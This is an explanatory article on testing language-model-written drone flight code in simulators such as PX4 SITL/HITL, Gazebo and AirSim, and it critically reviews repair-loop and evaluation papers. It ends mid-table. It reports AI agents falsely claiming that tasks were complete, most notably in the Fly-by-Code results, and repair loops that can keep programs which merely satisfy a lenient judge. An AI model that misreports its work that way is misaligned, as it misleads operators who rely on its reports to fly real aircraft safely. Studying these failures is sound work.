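# Testing language-model-generated drone missions in simulation before real flight

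## How a drone mission is rehearsed in simulation

A small drone that flies by itself depends on an autopilot, which is firmware on a circuit board that keeps the aircraft level, estimates its position and carries out commands. People used to give these commands by clicking points on a map or writing a program. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models to write them. An operator says or types "survey the north field and come back", and the model turns the sentence into a plan, which can be a program, a list of waypoints or a series of commands. A rehearsal is a simulated flight of that plan before the real one.

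Drone missions are rehearsed in simulation because language models can write flight code that runs but does the wrong thing, and in a simulator that mistake wastes only a few minutes of computing. Drone developers have tested their own software this way since before language models, mostly with PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots. PX4's *Simulation* recommends it as a quick and safe way to test changed code before a flight. It is harder to determine how well a simulated flight predicts the real one, and much of the evidence comes from experiments that didn't involve a language model.

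### From a sentence to the motors

If the operator speaks the request, a speech recogniser first transcribes it. The language model turns the text into a plan. Then either the generated program or a ground control station (the operator's flight software, usually on a laptop) sends the plan to the autopilot in MAVLink, a message format that both PX4 and ArduPilot use.

To upload a five-item mission under MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol*, the ground station first sends the number of items. The drone then requests each item in turn, starting with item 0, and after receiving the last one returns an acknowledgment containing either "accepted" or an error code. If a reply does not arrive, the sender repeats its message. The recommended timeout is 1.5 seconds, or 250 milliseconds for plan items, and the recommended maximum is five retries. An error cancels the upload and leaves the previous mission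 in place.

Each mission item holds a number for the command (such as take off, fly to a waypoint or land) and up to seven parameters. For a waypoint, the last three are latitude, longitude and altitude. A separate field, the frame, sets the reference point for the altitude. One MAVLink frame measures altitude from mean sea level, and another measures it from the home position, normally the launch point. An altitude of "80" can therefore mean two very different heights, and the acknowledgment looks the same for both.

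Once the mission is uploaded, PX4 flies the drone in a straight line from each waypoint to the next. As soon as the drone comes within a set radius of a waypoint, PX4 turns it towards the following one. PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)* states that it plans no other kind of path. Inner control loops convert the line into a speed, the speed into a tilt and a total thrust, and those into a command for each motor.

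A plan written as a program, usually in Python, can skip the upload and send commands one by one during the flight. Because the program can wait, measure and branch between commands, it is harder to check in advance than a list of points.

### One step of the simulated flight

In software-in-the-loop (SITL) simulation, the real autopilot code runs on an ordinary computer, and a simulator replaces the aircraft, the air and the sensors. ArduPilot's *SITL Simulator (Software in the Loop)* describes compiling the autopilot code with an ordinary C++ compiler so that it can run on a PC.

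Suppose the drone weighs 2 kilograms and the simulator advances in steps of 4 milliseconds. The physics engine converts the latest motor commands to thrust, for instance 21.6 newtons upward. Gravity pulls down with 19.6 newtons. Ignoring air drag, the net force is 2 newtons upward, so the drone accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and its climb rate increases by 4 millimetres per second during the step. The simulator then computes the sensor readings. An accelerometer registers the push of the rotors but not the pull of gravity, so the simulated one reports 10.8 metres per second squared rather than 1, plus some noise. The autopilot corrects the readings for gravity, combines them with its earlier estimate of position, speed and attitude, compares the result with the planned position, and sends new motor commands, which the physics engine applies in the next step.

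PX4 and its simulators run in lockstep. In the cycle described in an older edition of the PX4 guide, the simulator sends a time-stamped sensor message, which also sets the autopilot's clock. PX4 then does one round of estimation and control and returns an actuator message, which the simulator waits for before it continues. Because the simulator waits, a rehearsal can run at double speed or stop while a programmer steps through the code. But at double speed, a generated Python script that pauses for ten seconds by the computer's own clock pauses for twenty simulated seconds, and the drone keeps flying during that time.

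The simulator can also log both the aircraft's true position and the autopilot's estimate of it, so the two can be compared, which is rarely possible in a real flight. The recorded positions, states and events of a flight are called its trace.

Even with lockstep, two runs of the same test can differ. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of over 5,000 simulated PX4 flights around obstacles, with no language model involved. They warn that repeating a test can send the drone around an obstacle by a different route, and that the test can pass on some runs and fail on others, because the sensors, path planning and simulator all contain some randomness. This matters most for flights with thin safety margins, since a plan that aims straight at a wall should fail every time.

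### The same loop on the real flight controller

Lockstep simulation hides the deadlines that an overloaded processor would miss, because the simulator waits for the autopilot however slow it is. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation (HITL) removes this waiting. The autopilot runs on the physical flight controller and receives simulated sensor data, usually over a USB or serial cable, so the test includes the board's processor, operating system and communication ports. Delays now affect the simulation, and PX4's *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)* notes that WiFi is usually too unreliable for the link.

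The HITL configuration starts none of the real sensors, PX4 blocks the motors, and a physics model still computes the motion, so the test will not reveal a badly mounted compass or a cracked propeller. Wind, sensor faults and battery drain appear only to the extent that someone has written them into the simulation.

PX4's documentation is inconsistent about whether HITL exercises more of the autopilot's code than SITL. *Hardware Simulation* says that simulation on the flight controller covers more of the flight code and can reveal problems that don't appear on a desktop computer. The HITL page says the opposite about code coverage, because in HITL mode some core modules bypass part of their normal work and the simulated data enters the system at a different point. For simulation with an external physics program, the HITL page seems more reliable because it explains why coverage differs. It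 also says that some boards need rebuilt firmware before HITL will work, so the rehearsal on those boards uses a slightly different build from the one they would otherwise fly with.

Hardware-in-the-loop (HITL) simulation is good for finding timing and connection problems. Software-in-the-loop (SITL) simulation is nearly as good as HITL for checking whether a language model's plan does what the operator asked, and it takes far less effort.

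### What the simulators compute

The choice of simulator determines which errors a test can reveal. The table draws on PX4's *Симуляція* (a newer Ukrainian edition of the simulation page), the ArduPilot page above, and IAMAI Simulations' *Project AirSim* (the documentation for AirSim's main successor).

| Simulator | Motion of the aircraft | Surroundings | Simulated sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebo | Separate physics engine | 3D scenes that the user can build | Camera, lidar, depth, inertial, GPS, barometer, compass |
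| Project AirSim | Physics component that the user can replace | Photorealistic scenes in the Unreal game engine | Camera, lidar, radar, battery and others |
| ArduPilot's built-in simulator | Flight dynamics models for many vehicle types | No detailed 3D scene; outside programs can add one | Flight sensors, with optional lidar and optical flow |
| SIH (built into PX4) | Small physics model inside the autopilot | No custom scenes | Inertial, GPS, barometer, compass, airspeed |

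ArduPilot's *Using SITL with PteroSim* describes how ArduPilot's simulator can also be paired with PteroSim, a newer Unreal-based program that supplies the flight dynamics, scene and sensors while ArduPilot acts only as the flight controller. Photorealism matters when a plan depends on camera images, but a list of waypoints can be tested with plain grey boxes, as long as they are solid, the right size and in the right place.

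Many published results rely on simulators that their developers no longer maintain. Support for Gazebo Classic, the older version of Gazebo, ended on 31 January 2025, according to Open Robotics' *Gazebo Classic and Citadel End of Life*. PX4's core developers no longer recommend it and are leaving its support to volunteers. Yet PX4's hardware-in-the-loop (HITL) page still lists it as the only external simulator for compatible airframes, so readers who follow that page will use retired software. Project AirSim is maintained and supports HITL with PX4, including simulated cameras and buildings. Simulation-in-hardware (SIH) also runs on the flight controller and needs no external program, but it doesn't simulate buildings, so it can't show whether a mission would hit one.

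Each release of its replacement, now called Gazebo, has its own end-of-support date. Harmonic is supported until September 2028, according to ROSCon's *The State of Gazebo*. Support for Ionic ends in December 2026, and in *Gazebo Ionic reaching end-of-life in December, 2026*, Open Robotics directs Ionic users to a successor called Jetty.

Microsoft Research created AirSim in 2017 as an open-source simulator but has since archived it and no longer updates it, according to its *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform*. Microsoft retired AirSim when it launched a commercial platform, Project AirSim, which it later dropped too. Former AirSim engineers at the company IAMAI Simulations now continue Project AirSim under an open-source licence. It connects to PX4 in both SITL and HITL, and IAMAI Simulations' *Project AirSim v0.2.0*, released in June 2026, added support for a recent version of Unreal.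 Two other teams are developing the original AirSim code. Codex Laboratories promises SITL with both PX4 and ArduPilot in *Welcome to Colosseum, a successor of AirSim*, and Cosys-Lab maintains Cosys-AirSim. ArduPilot's built-in simulator has not had these interruptions because it is part of the autopilot's own code.

### A wrong altitude

In a hypothetical mission, an operator asks for photographs of a field behind a warehouse. The ground is flat and 60 metres above sea level, and the warehouse, which is 30 metres tall, stands between the launch point and the field. The language model writes a plan with a take-off, a waypoint in front of the warehouse, a waypoint over the field and a return. Both waypoints are at an altitude of 80 metres, which would clear the roof by 50 metres if measured from the launch point. But the plan sets the altitude frame to mean sea level, so the waypoints are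 only 20 metres above the ground. The error shows up on the straight leg between them, where the drone hits the warehouse wall 10 metres below the roof.

A program check finds no problems because the code parses, the command and the frame both exist, and 80 is below any altitude limit a cautious rule would set, such as 120 metres.

The autopilot accepts the plan too. PX4 runs feasibility checks when a mission arrives and again before it starts. The most important checks listed by its developers are for a mission item that conflicts with a geofence (a virtual boundary set by the operator) and for a missing take-off or landing where the settings require one. A first waypoint too far from home only triggers a warning. None of these checks uses a map of buildings. PX4 would have blocked the mission if the operator had fenced off the warehouse and the plan had put a waypoint inside the fence,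 but both waypoints here are in the open.

In Gazebo or Project AirSim, with the warehouse in the scene, the drone hits the wall, which reveals the error. Its position in the trace stops advancing, and the autopilot, which sends a message on reaching each waypoint, never sends one for the second. Even a crude test oracle, meaning the rule, program or judge that decides from a trace whether a flight passed, would fail this flight.

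The rehearsal works only if the simulated site resembles the real one in two respects. First, the warehouse must be there. In SIH, the drone would fly through empty air where the wall should be and complete the mission. Second, the launch point must have the right elevation. If the simulated ground is at sea level, as it easily might be in a scene that nobody has adapted, the two altitude frames agree, the drone passes 50 metres above the roof, and the rehearsal shows no problem. In both cases the oracle passes a plan that violates the mission, which is a false acceptance.

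Reading the code helps little, because neither the 60 nor the 30 appears in it. A reviewer sees the number 80 next to `MAV_FRAME_GLOBAL_INT`, where the correct plan would have `MAV_FRAME_GLOBAL_RELATIVE_ALT_INT`. A reviewer who knew the site's elevation and the building's height could find the fault with one subtraction, but would have to think of doing it.

People can miss even simple errors when they review commands. *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (Feng, Snoussi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses CodeT5, a small open model for program code, fine-tuned to write commands for AirSim. The system shows each command to the operator, who confirms it with a keystroke. In one printed example, the operator asks the drone to move forward 2 metres, but the generated command sets a speed of 2 metres per second for 2 seconds, or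 about 4 metres of travel. The operator confirms the command, the program prints "Completed!", and the figure presents the exchange as a success. Comparing the drone's simulated positions before and after the move would have exposed the mistake.

### The first trials with language models

The first well-known example of a language model connected to a drone simulator dates from 2023, when Vemprala and colleagues at Microsoft published a framework for using ChatGPT with robots, along with a tool that connected ChatGPT to AirSim. According to Feng and colleagues, the tool offered a simple environment for drone navigation and a single application, wind turbine inspection. The same year, Tazir, Mancas and Dutoit linked ChatGPT to PX4 and Gazebo. These early systems mostly gave the model a few ready-made functions to call, in a layer between it and the drone, because models of the time could not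 reliably write the flight code themselves.

A group at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group followed the change over several years of testing. Crase, Pywell and Rosser (2025) report in *AI Large Language Models for control of uncrewed aerial systems* that early models often called Python packages and functions that did not exist. For their latest tests, they removed the intermediate layer and let the models run code directly in a terminal window. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and open models from Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Google. The models installed ArduPilot's simulator and the necessary Python packages on their own. A basic flight task was to climb to 20 metres, fly 100 metres north, return and land. Harder requests included a circle of 100 metres radius and "fly 1km towards Sydney".

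ArduPilot's simulator matches the real interface so closely that launching a simulated drone and launching a real one can differ only in the port or network address that receives the commands. Crase and colleagues therefore suggest running the simulator on the ground station laptop and trying each generated program there before sending it to the aircraft, including when the operator sets a new task mid-flight. They do not discuss the risk that a program meant for the simulator will fly the real drone if it contains the wrong address.

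The models generally managed the tasks, but not consistently on the first attempt. In one failure, the drone took off and kept climbing indefinitely, while the model proceeded as if the drone had flown north and completed every stage of the mission. A single altitude reading from the simulator is enough to reveal this failure, which would be missed by a program that only checked whether it had reached its own last line. When the models observed such an outcome or the user told them about it, they quickly revised the code, and this often worked. Crase and colleagues give no success rates or attempt counts, so their paper supports the claim that feedback from the simulator helps but doesn't show how much.

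## Repairing flight code from simulator feedback

In *Large Language Model-Driven Closed-Loop UAV Operation with Semantic Observations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) automated the cycle of writing, simulating and rewriting flight code, and measured how often it produced a correct program.

The system has no short name in its own paper. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) calls it CLG without explaining the abbreviation, which is probably short for "closed-loop GSCE". The system's code repository is named CLGSCE, where CL almost certainly means "closed loop". GSCE is the same developers' earlier prompt for writing drone code, which contains guidelines, skill APIs (the functions the model may call), constraints and examples.

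### From a wrong flight to a rewritten program

CLG uses o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025, as both generator and evaluator, with a different prompt for each. The generator writes a Python program for the task, AirSim flies the program with its default quadcopter, and the evaluator only judges the flight. The group's later paper lists the same scores under AirSim's own simple flight controller, so these simulated flights apparently ran without PX4 or ArduPilot.

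After each action, the system records the drone's position north, east and down, along with its heading. A short routine subtracts the previous values and describes the change in words. If the second coordinate changes from 0 to 5 and the heading is 0, the routine writes that the drone flew 5 metres east while facing north, and adds the new position. If an action crashes, the error message goes into the text instead. The evaluator then compares this description with the task and answers "YES", or "NO" with a list of mismatches.

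In one printed example, the drone must climb 5 metres and inspect a square with 5-metre sides by flying forward, right, backward and left. On each side, it must face at right angles to its direction of travel. It must then climb another 5 metres and fly the same square in reverse.

The first square ends with a leg to the west, so the reversed square should begin with a leg to the east. In the first round, the generator's program instead subtracts 5 from the east coordinate at action 12, which puts the simulated drone 5 metres west of the starting corner, outside the square. The evaluator returns "NO", with the explanation that the drone flew west instead of east, so the second square starts in the wrong place.

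In the second round, the generator changes the minus sign to a plus. AirSim runs the new program, the description now shows the drone flying east, and the evaluator returns "YES". CLG then treats the program as ready for a real drone.

A syntax check would have passed both versions of the code, but the repair did not depend on physics, since a careful reader could have found the wrong sign.

If the evaluator still outputs "NO" after the last permitted round, a person is supposed to step in. The published algorithm returns the latest program whether or not it passed, so anyone who builds on it has to keep track of which programs passed.

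### What the evaluator lets through

Wang and colleagues first tried 44 simple tasks of one or two actions, which o3-mini solved every time without feedback. The 20 harder tasks were more informative. They had 6 to 19 actions each and were mostly squares, stacked squares and figures of eight. The group ran each task three times and counted a run as a success only if every action matched a reference list of movements to within 1 metre on each axis and 4 degrees of heading. The tolerance allows for AirSim's simulated sensor noise, although 1 metre is generous when a side is only 5 metres long.

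Without feedback, 40 of 60 runs succeeded (66.7%). CLG raised this to 51 of 60 (85%). The rate was 73.3% when the evaluator received raw coordinates instead of sentences. It fell to 50%, worse than with no feedback, when a single model instance both wrote the code and judged the flight descriptions. CLG uses the same underlying model for both roles, so its advantage over self-review must come from the separate conversation and the evaluator's more detailed prompt. CLG's score also varied between evaluations. When Astu and colleagues ran it as a baseline, they counted only 11 of 20 navigation tasks as solved.

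The group also tested the evaluator on its own, giving it one correct and one incorrect flight description for each task. It accepted 98.3% of the correct descriptions and wrongly accepted 10% of the incorrect ones.

The loop makes this error rate more serious because it stops at the first "YES", so each extra round gives a wrong program another chance to pass. Suppose the generator never fixes a faulty program, and the evaluator has an independent 10% chance of passing it in each round. The chance that it passes within six rounds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Real errors are not independent, because an evaluator that catches a mistake once will probably catch it again, so the true figure should be lower.

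Success was highest at six rounds and then declined slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to change an answer when someone questions it. This can lead the generator to alter correct code. They did not test this explanation separately.

The nine failed runs came from four tasks. One task failed in all three runs, each time with 94.4% of its actions correct, which would fit one wrong action out of 18. The paper doesn't report how many of the nine programs the evaluator had approved and how many had run out of rounds. This matters to an operator because a person reviews the programs that run out of rounds, but approved programs go to the drone.

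### Predicting a flight from its code

Since many of these mistakes are visible in the code, the same group tried removing the simulator. In Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation*, a language model reads the program and predicts the resulting flight in text. The rest of the loop stays the same. The group made this change because setting up a simulator takes expertise, and a task such as watching an area for 15 minutes can take a long time to simulate.

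The model's prompt lists six functions, including take-off, landing and flying to a position, and gives the rules of the coordinate system and example programs with descriptions of their flights. The model works through the program line by line, tracking position and heading. In one published case, a comment in the code says the drone moves forward, or north, but the code adds 5 to the east coordinate. The prompt tells the model to follow the code, not the comments, and the model correctly describes a flight to the east. The evaluator spots the mismatch, and the generator fixes the program.

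The group claims that the model's flight predictions are over 97.5% accurate compared with AirSim and with PX4 in Gazebo. They wrote a correct reference program for each of the 20 harder CLG tasks, had the model predict each flight, and counted the predictions that accurately described the trajectory. The score was 97.5% for o3-mini and 100% for o4-mini, a later small model from OpenAI. The paper gives one figure per model, without separating the two simulators, and omits the number of predictions and any numerical tolerance for "accurate". A score of exactly 97.5% is possible with 39 correct predictions out of 40, or two per program, but not with one or three predictions per program.

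The bigger problem is that every program in this test was correct, whereas simulation matters most in a repair loop when the program is wrong. A model that assumed the code did what its author intended would do well on correct programs, and the prompt even includes an instruction to "infer the intention" of the code.

For a second test, Wang and colleagues created faulty programs by adding at least one wrong action to a program for each task. They then checked whether the evaluator reached the right verdict and explanation from the predicted flight. It did so for 90% of the faulty programs with o3-mini and 91.7% with o4-mini, compared with 91.7% and 93.3% when it used descriptions from a real simulator. This is better evidence for the method than the 97.5% result because it tests whether the predictions let the evaluator recognize faulty programs.

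The group then flew the repaired programs in both simulators. The table shows the share of runs in which every action was correct.

| Feedback used for repair | AirSim, o3-mini | AirSim, o4-mini | PX4 and Gazebo, o3-mini | PX4 and Gazebo, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges the code directly | 43.3% | 33.3% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| Simulator, raw coordinates | 73.3% | 81.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
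| Simulator, flight described in words (CLG) | 85.0% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| Text-based simulation | 85.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 93.3% |

Text-based simulation did about as well as CLG. Asking a model directly whether the code matched the task did much worse, so the benefit seems to come from having the model write out the flight first.

The group also flew eight of the 20 tasks on a real quadcopter running PX4, with programs that had gone through only text-based simulation. The success rate was 87.5% with o3-mini and 91.7% with o4-mini. The paper doesn't explain what went wrong in the failed flights.

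Text-based simulation cannot detect anything that isn't in the code or the prompt. The prompt contains no wind, buildings, battery, sensor errors or autopilot settings, and every command is treated as if the drone carried it out exactly. The flight into the warehouse wall in the earlier example would appear as an ordinary trip between two waypoints. With Crase and colleagues' endlessly climbing drone, the text would probably repeat the model's mistake. The method makes a 15-minute watch quick to check, but it can't show whether the battery would last that long.

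It may also miss ordinary software errors. One example program in the published prompt calls `get_yaw()`, but the prompt lists the function as `aw.get_yaw()`. Python would stop there with an error unless the program had defined the shorter name elsewhere, yet the sample answer describes a complete flight. The same answer also swaps east and west, contradicting the prompt's coordinate rules. Either the models worked despite the faulty example, or the printed prompt differs from the one used in the experiments.

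### Feedback from cameras and physical tests

Describing a flight as a list of movements is enough when the task is only to make those movements, but not when success depends on what happens to an object. *Fly-by-Code* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses a drone with a robotic arm. Its coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, has to move tools, open a cabinet or push boxes into line. For example, an open gripper shows that the drone has released a hammer, but the hammer may be on the floor.

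They compared three kinds of feedback in simulation:

- In the basic condition, the agent received the program's log and the camera images from the end of the attempt.
- The trace condition added a record of each function call and key images from the flight.
- With "active feedback", the agent wrote a second program after each attempt to investigate what was still unclear, either by flying the camera to a better viewpoint or by testing something physically.

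Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the programs, and each condition had ten trials on each of six tasks. The agent could revise its program up to ten times, and the simulator returned to its starting state before each new attempt. The environment scored the task separately, so the researchers could compare the agent's claim of success with the actual result.

| Feedback | Tasks completed | False claims of completion |
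|---|---|---|
| Log and final images | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 25 |
| Added trace and key images | 29 of 60 (48.3%) | 19 |
| Active feedback | 45 of 60 (75%) | 5 |

In one trial, the agent's program reported that it had put two tools in place. The agent then wrote another program to check the basket, the shelf and the floor, found that both tools had fallen, and rejected the first program's report. In another trial, the agent had to carry bottles in baskets without knowing how much the drone could lift. A test lift with 1.2 kilograms failed, so the next program regrouped the bottles into loads of at most 1.1 kilograms, and the drone carried both loads.

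More data alone did not produce the same gains. When agents could freely search the full videos and logs but had no separate diagnostic stage, they succeeded in 20% to 50% of trials on the cabinet task, at most half their rate with active feedback. On the payload task, Opus 5 never succeeded with free search but always did with active feedback. Free access to the recordings did help the newer Opus 5.5 on that task.

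Lee and colleagues then ran the finished programs on a physical drone without changing the source code. It completed the two-tool task in four of five trials and the cabinet task in three of five. Each run took about eight to nine minutes, and the starting position and heading varied. The uncertainty is large with only five trials per task, and a 95% confidence interval for four successes in five trials is about 28% to 99%.

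These hardware rates aren't comparable with the simulation scores because the simulation trials test whether the agent can arrive at a working program, while the hardware trials test how reliably a finished program runs. Lee and colleagues also caution that their method does not make it safe for an agent to run its tests on a real aircraft.

### Does repair fit the program to the simulator?

A model that keeps rewriting a program until it passes a simulated flight may produce one that works in the simulator and satisfies its checker but fails outdoors. This can happen even though the model's weights don't change, because the loop keeps whichever program passes.

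CLG's 85% comes from comparison with reference movements, so a lenient evaluator could not have inflated it directly. But an operator with a new task has no reference movements and must rely on the evaluator. Because the same model generates and evaluates the code, it may also misread an ambiguous request the same way in both roles.

CLG's evaluator prompt also seems tailored to its test tasks. One of its rules specifies which way the drone should face when inspecting a square, and one of its examples is a correct 4-metre square path. Without these rules and examples, the success rate was 75%, which may better indicate how well CLG would handle unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

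CLG used AirSim both to repair its programs and to score them, so its results can't show whether the repairs were fitted to AirSim. The text-based experiment partly answers that question. Its repairs used neither AirSim nor Gazebo, yet the repaired programs did about as well in both simulators as programs repaired with simulator feedback, and most of the flights on the real drone succeeded. This suggests that the repairs mainly fixed real mistakes, such as wrong directions and coordinates. The experiment is weak evidence about whether repairs can fit a simulator's physics, because the tasks were short flights through open air, where any reasonable simulator would give nearly the same path.

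Simulated physics matters more in Fly-by-Code, where the agent can measure the simulated world and use the results in its next program. The 1.1-kilogram limit came from a simulated aircraft, and a real one with a weaker battery might lift less. The agent also chose contact points for the box-pushing task based on simulated pushes. Lee and colleagues tested two other tasks on hardware. The successful cabinet trials show that programs refined in simulation can handle some real contact, but the group did not fly programs made with the weaker kinds of feedback for comparison.

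A direct test of whether the repairs help outside AirSim would be to fly both the first drafts and the repaired programs in a second simulator with different wind, payload and sensor errors. In AirSim, CLG's repairs raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points. If they raised it by only 5 points in the second simulator, most of the improvement would be specific to AirSim. None of the three papers reports this comparison.

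## AeroEval: checking the program, then the simulated flight

AeroEval, an October 2026 system by Astu and colleagues, checks a program first and flies it in the simulator only if it passes, whereas the CLG loop of Wang and colleagues checks a program only after a simulated flight. AeroEval also handles missions with many correct routes, such as searching a field for a person.

AeroEval checks programs written by two generators. CLG writes programs for 20 short navigation tasks taken from its own experiments, and AeroGen writes them for five longer missions. Astu and Simmhan (2026) built AeroGen around a long structured prompt. The fixed part of the prompt contains guidelines, flight constraints, examples and descriptions of the functions a program may call. The rest changes with the mission and describes the drone, the site with its obstacles, and the available computing and image-analysis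 services. The language model turns a request of about 70 to 100 words into a program of 70 to 407 lines.

The five missions are delivering to several destinations, surveying a farm, inspecting a cable, searching for radio towers and inspecting them, and searching for a person and following them.

### From the program to a verdict

For a mission such as delivering parcels to two addresses and returning to the depot, AeroEval first runs the program through Python's parser, which finds malformed code and reports its line number. It then compares the function calls with a list of functions the drone's software provides, and a language model checks whether the calls come in a sensible order.

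Next, the intent check uses a language model to list the phases, limits and events that the request implies and to look for code that handles each one. This can catch a program that skips the second address or never returns to the depot. The check doesn't have to show that the route avoids every building, because the simulated flight will test that.

A program that passes all three checks then controls a simulated PX4 quadcopter in Gazebo, in a custom scene with roads, buildings, farms and radio towers. (The navigation tasks use AirSim.) AeroEval then evaluates the flight trace.

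When a check fails, the generator receives a record of the stage, the violation, the evidence and a suggested correction. It then rewrites the program, which starts again at the syntax check because a change to the route can easily break the code. If none of the first 15 programs passes, AeroEval stops and refers the mission to a person.

### Measured distances and a language-model judge

For the navigation tasks, a numerical comparator checks the flight against a reference path. The flight must have the same number of waypoints as the reference, and each waypoint must be within 2 metres of its counterpart. Some missions also have conditions on how the flight ends.

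The comparator always gives the same verdict on the same trace, but it is crude. A program that adds a harmless stop halfway along a straight side fails because of the extra waypoint. A program that flies a rectangle of 3.1 by 5 metres instead of a 5-metre square passes, because the two misplaced corners are 1.9 metres off, which is within the tolerance.

AeroEval also needs someone to supply the reference path. Its loop corrects each program against the same path that defines success, whereas CLG's evaluator relies only on the request. An operator who already had such a path could upload it to the autopilot and skip the language model.

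A farm survey can follow many good routes, so a language model judges the trace for the five longer missions. It receives the flight as a list of positions, each with a heading and a hovering time, along with the request, the program, the recorded events, and text descriptions of the drone and the site. It checks whether the drone avoided the obstacles, kept to its altitude limits, covered the whole area, pointed its camera the right way, and reacted properly to events, for example by switching from searching to following when it detected the person.

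The judge has no geometry software. If a drone's camera covers a strip 8 metres wide and the drone flies lanes 10 metres apart, the camera misses 2 metres of ground between each pair of lanes. The judge has to work this out from the coordinates and the text, although a short program could calculate it exactly.

### What the checks caught

CLG alone completed 11 of the 20 navigation tasks, and CLG with AeroEval completed 19. The combination completed all nine tasks that CLG alone had failed, but failed one that CLG alone had completed. In that task, the drone had to fly a square, reach a set altitude and hold a set heading, and all 15 attempts failed. With AeroEval, successful tasks took 3.3 programs on average, compared with 2.1 for CLG alone. Since AeroEval had the reference path, the result mainly shows how much exact feedback helps a repair loop.

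For the longer missions, o3-mini wrote the programs and did the judging. The table gives the results of ten runs per mission. Its last three columns count the individual programs written during the AeroEval runs.

| Mission | Successful runs, AeroGen alone | Successful runs, with AeroEval | Programs written | Passed program checks | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 60 | 25 | 13 |
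| Farm survey | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 75 | 36 | 9 |
| Cable inspection | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Radio tower inspection | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 128 | 70 | 6 |
| Search and track | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| All missions | 17 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 293 | 151 | 48 |

About half of the programs passed the program checks, but two-thirds of those then failed in the simulator or the judge rejected them. The judge rejected nothing in the cable and search-and-track missions, so the increase from 5 to 10 successful search-and-track runs must have come from the program checks and the rewriting.

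Astu and colleagues also give the number of accepted programs as 44. This matches the 44 successful runs, as expected if each run stops at its first acceptance. They don't explain the four extra programs, which belong to the delivery and farm survey missions.

The group tested each half of the system separately, with at most three rewrites per run. The program checks alone reached 44% success, the trajectory judge alone 56%, and the two together 88%.

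With only the program checks, eight of ten delivery runs produced a program that took the direct path and hit a building. All ten farm surveys started from the wrong edge of the field. All ten tower inspections flew at a wrong altitude or left gaps between lanes. A trace of the simulated flight clearly shows these mistakes, which are hard to see in code.

With only the trajectory judge, eight of ten tower inspections still flew too low or spaced their lanes too widely, and four of ten search-and-track runs misused the drone's functions. A simulated flight can miss a bad function call in a branch that never runs during the flight, such as the code that handles losing sight of the person.

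The 88% is hard to reconcile with the main experiment. The complete system also scored 88% there, but it could write up to 15 programs per run, while the comparison of the halves allowed only four. The ten tower runs in the main experiment used 12.8 programs on average. Four runs failed after 15 programs each, which leaves 68 programs for the six that succeeded, so at most two of the six can have finished within four programs. The 88% may have been copied from the main experiment. If so, the complete system had almost four times as many attempts as either half, and the benefit of combining the halves is smaller than it looks.

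The checks cost little but can be slow for an operator waiting in the field. One round of writing and checking costs about 3 cents with o3-mini. Including the simulated flights, a successful run took from about two minutes for search and track to 2.4 hours for a tower inspection.

### How many of the accepted programs are good?

Astu and colleagues count a run as successful when AeroEval's own checks accept one of its programs. The reliability of the 44 successes therefore depends on those checks and, for the longer missions, on the language-model judge in particular.

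The group tested the judge on 15 flights that experts had labelled. It accepted all three that the experts accepted, but also three of the 12 they rejected, a false-acceptance rate of 25%. Astu and colleagues conclude that the judge can't serve as a safeguard on its own.

Running the judge again would not help much. o3-mini gave the same verdict in all three repetitions on 14 of the 15 flights, so at least two of its three false acceptances recurred each time. A second model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a different verdict on two flights. Even if both differences corrected false acceptances, both models would still have accepted one bad flight.

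A 25% error rate matters more when most of the flights are bad. Suppose that the judge never rejects a good program and passes a quarter of the bad ones. If *g* of the 151 programs that reached it were good, it would accept

*g* + (151 − *g*)/4

programs. Setting this equal to 48 gives *g* ≈ 13.7. Only about 14 of the 48 accepted programs would be good, and the other 34 would be false acceptances. The bad programs outnumber the good ones so heavily that a quarter of them is more than all the good ones together.

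The answer depends heavily on the error rate, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| Assumed false-acceptance rate | Good programs among the 48 accepted |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43 |
| 10% | 37 |
| 15% | 30 |
| 20% | 22 |
| 25% | 14 |
| 30% | 4 |

Three errors in 12 flights are weak evidence for choosing a row. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 5% to 57%, but the rate can't be above 32% here, because the judge would then have accepted more than 48 programs even if all 151 were bad.

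The results for the separate missions suggest that 25% is too high a rate of accepting bad programs. In the cable and search-and-track missions, the judge accepted all 20 programs that reached it. If it catches three-quarters of bad programs, nearly all of those 20 must have been good. In the other three missions, it accepted 28 of the 131 programs that reached it. At a 25% rate, it should have accepted about 33 even if none of them was good. The pooled estimate of 14 good programs is the sum of 20 in the first two missions and an impossible minus 6 in the other three.

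The judge's error rate probably differs between missions. For tower inspections it can't have been above 9%, because only 6 of 70 programs passed. But even at 5%, about three bad tower programs would pass, half of the six that AeroEval accepted.

The loop satisfies its own checks in 88% of runs, but the share of runs that end with a correct program could be much lower. Experts could check this by reviewing the traces of the 44 successful runs.

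### Why AeroGen reports 100% by itself

The comparison with AeroGen alone has a problem too. By the paper's definition of success, AeroGen's 17 of 50 should mean that AeroEval's checks accepted 17 first attempts, but Astu and colleagues don't spell out how they scored this baseline. Astu and Simmhan report much better results for the same generator:

| Model | AeroGen alone, in its own paper | AeroGen alone, in the AeroEval paper | AeroGen with AeroEval |
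|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 64% | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 42% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | not tested | not tested |

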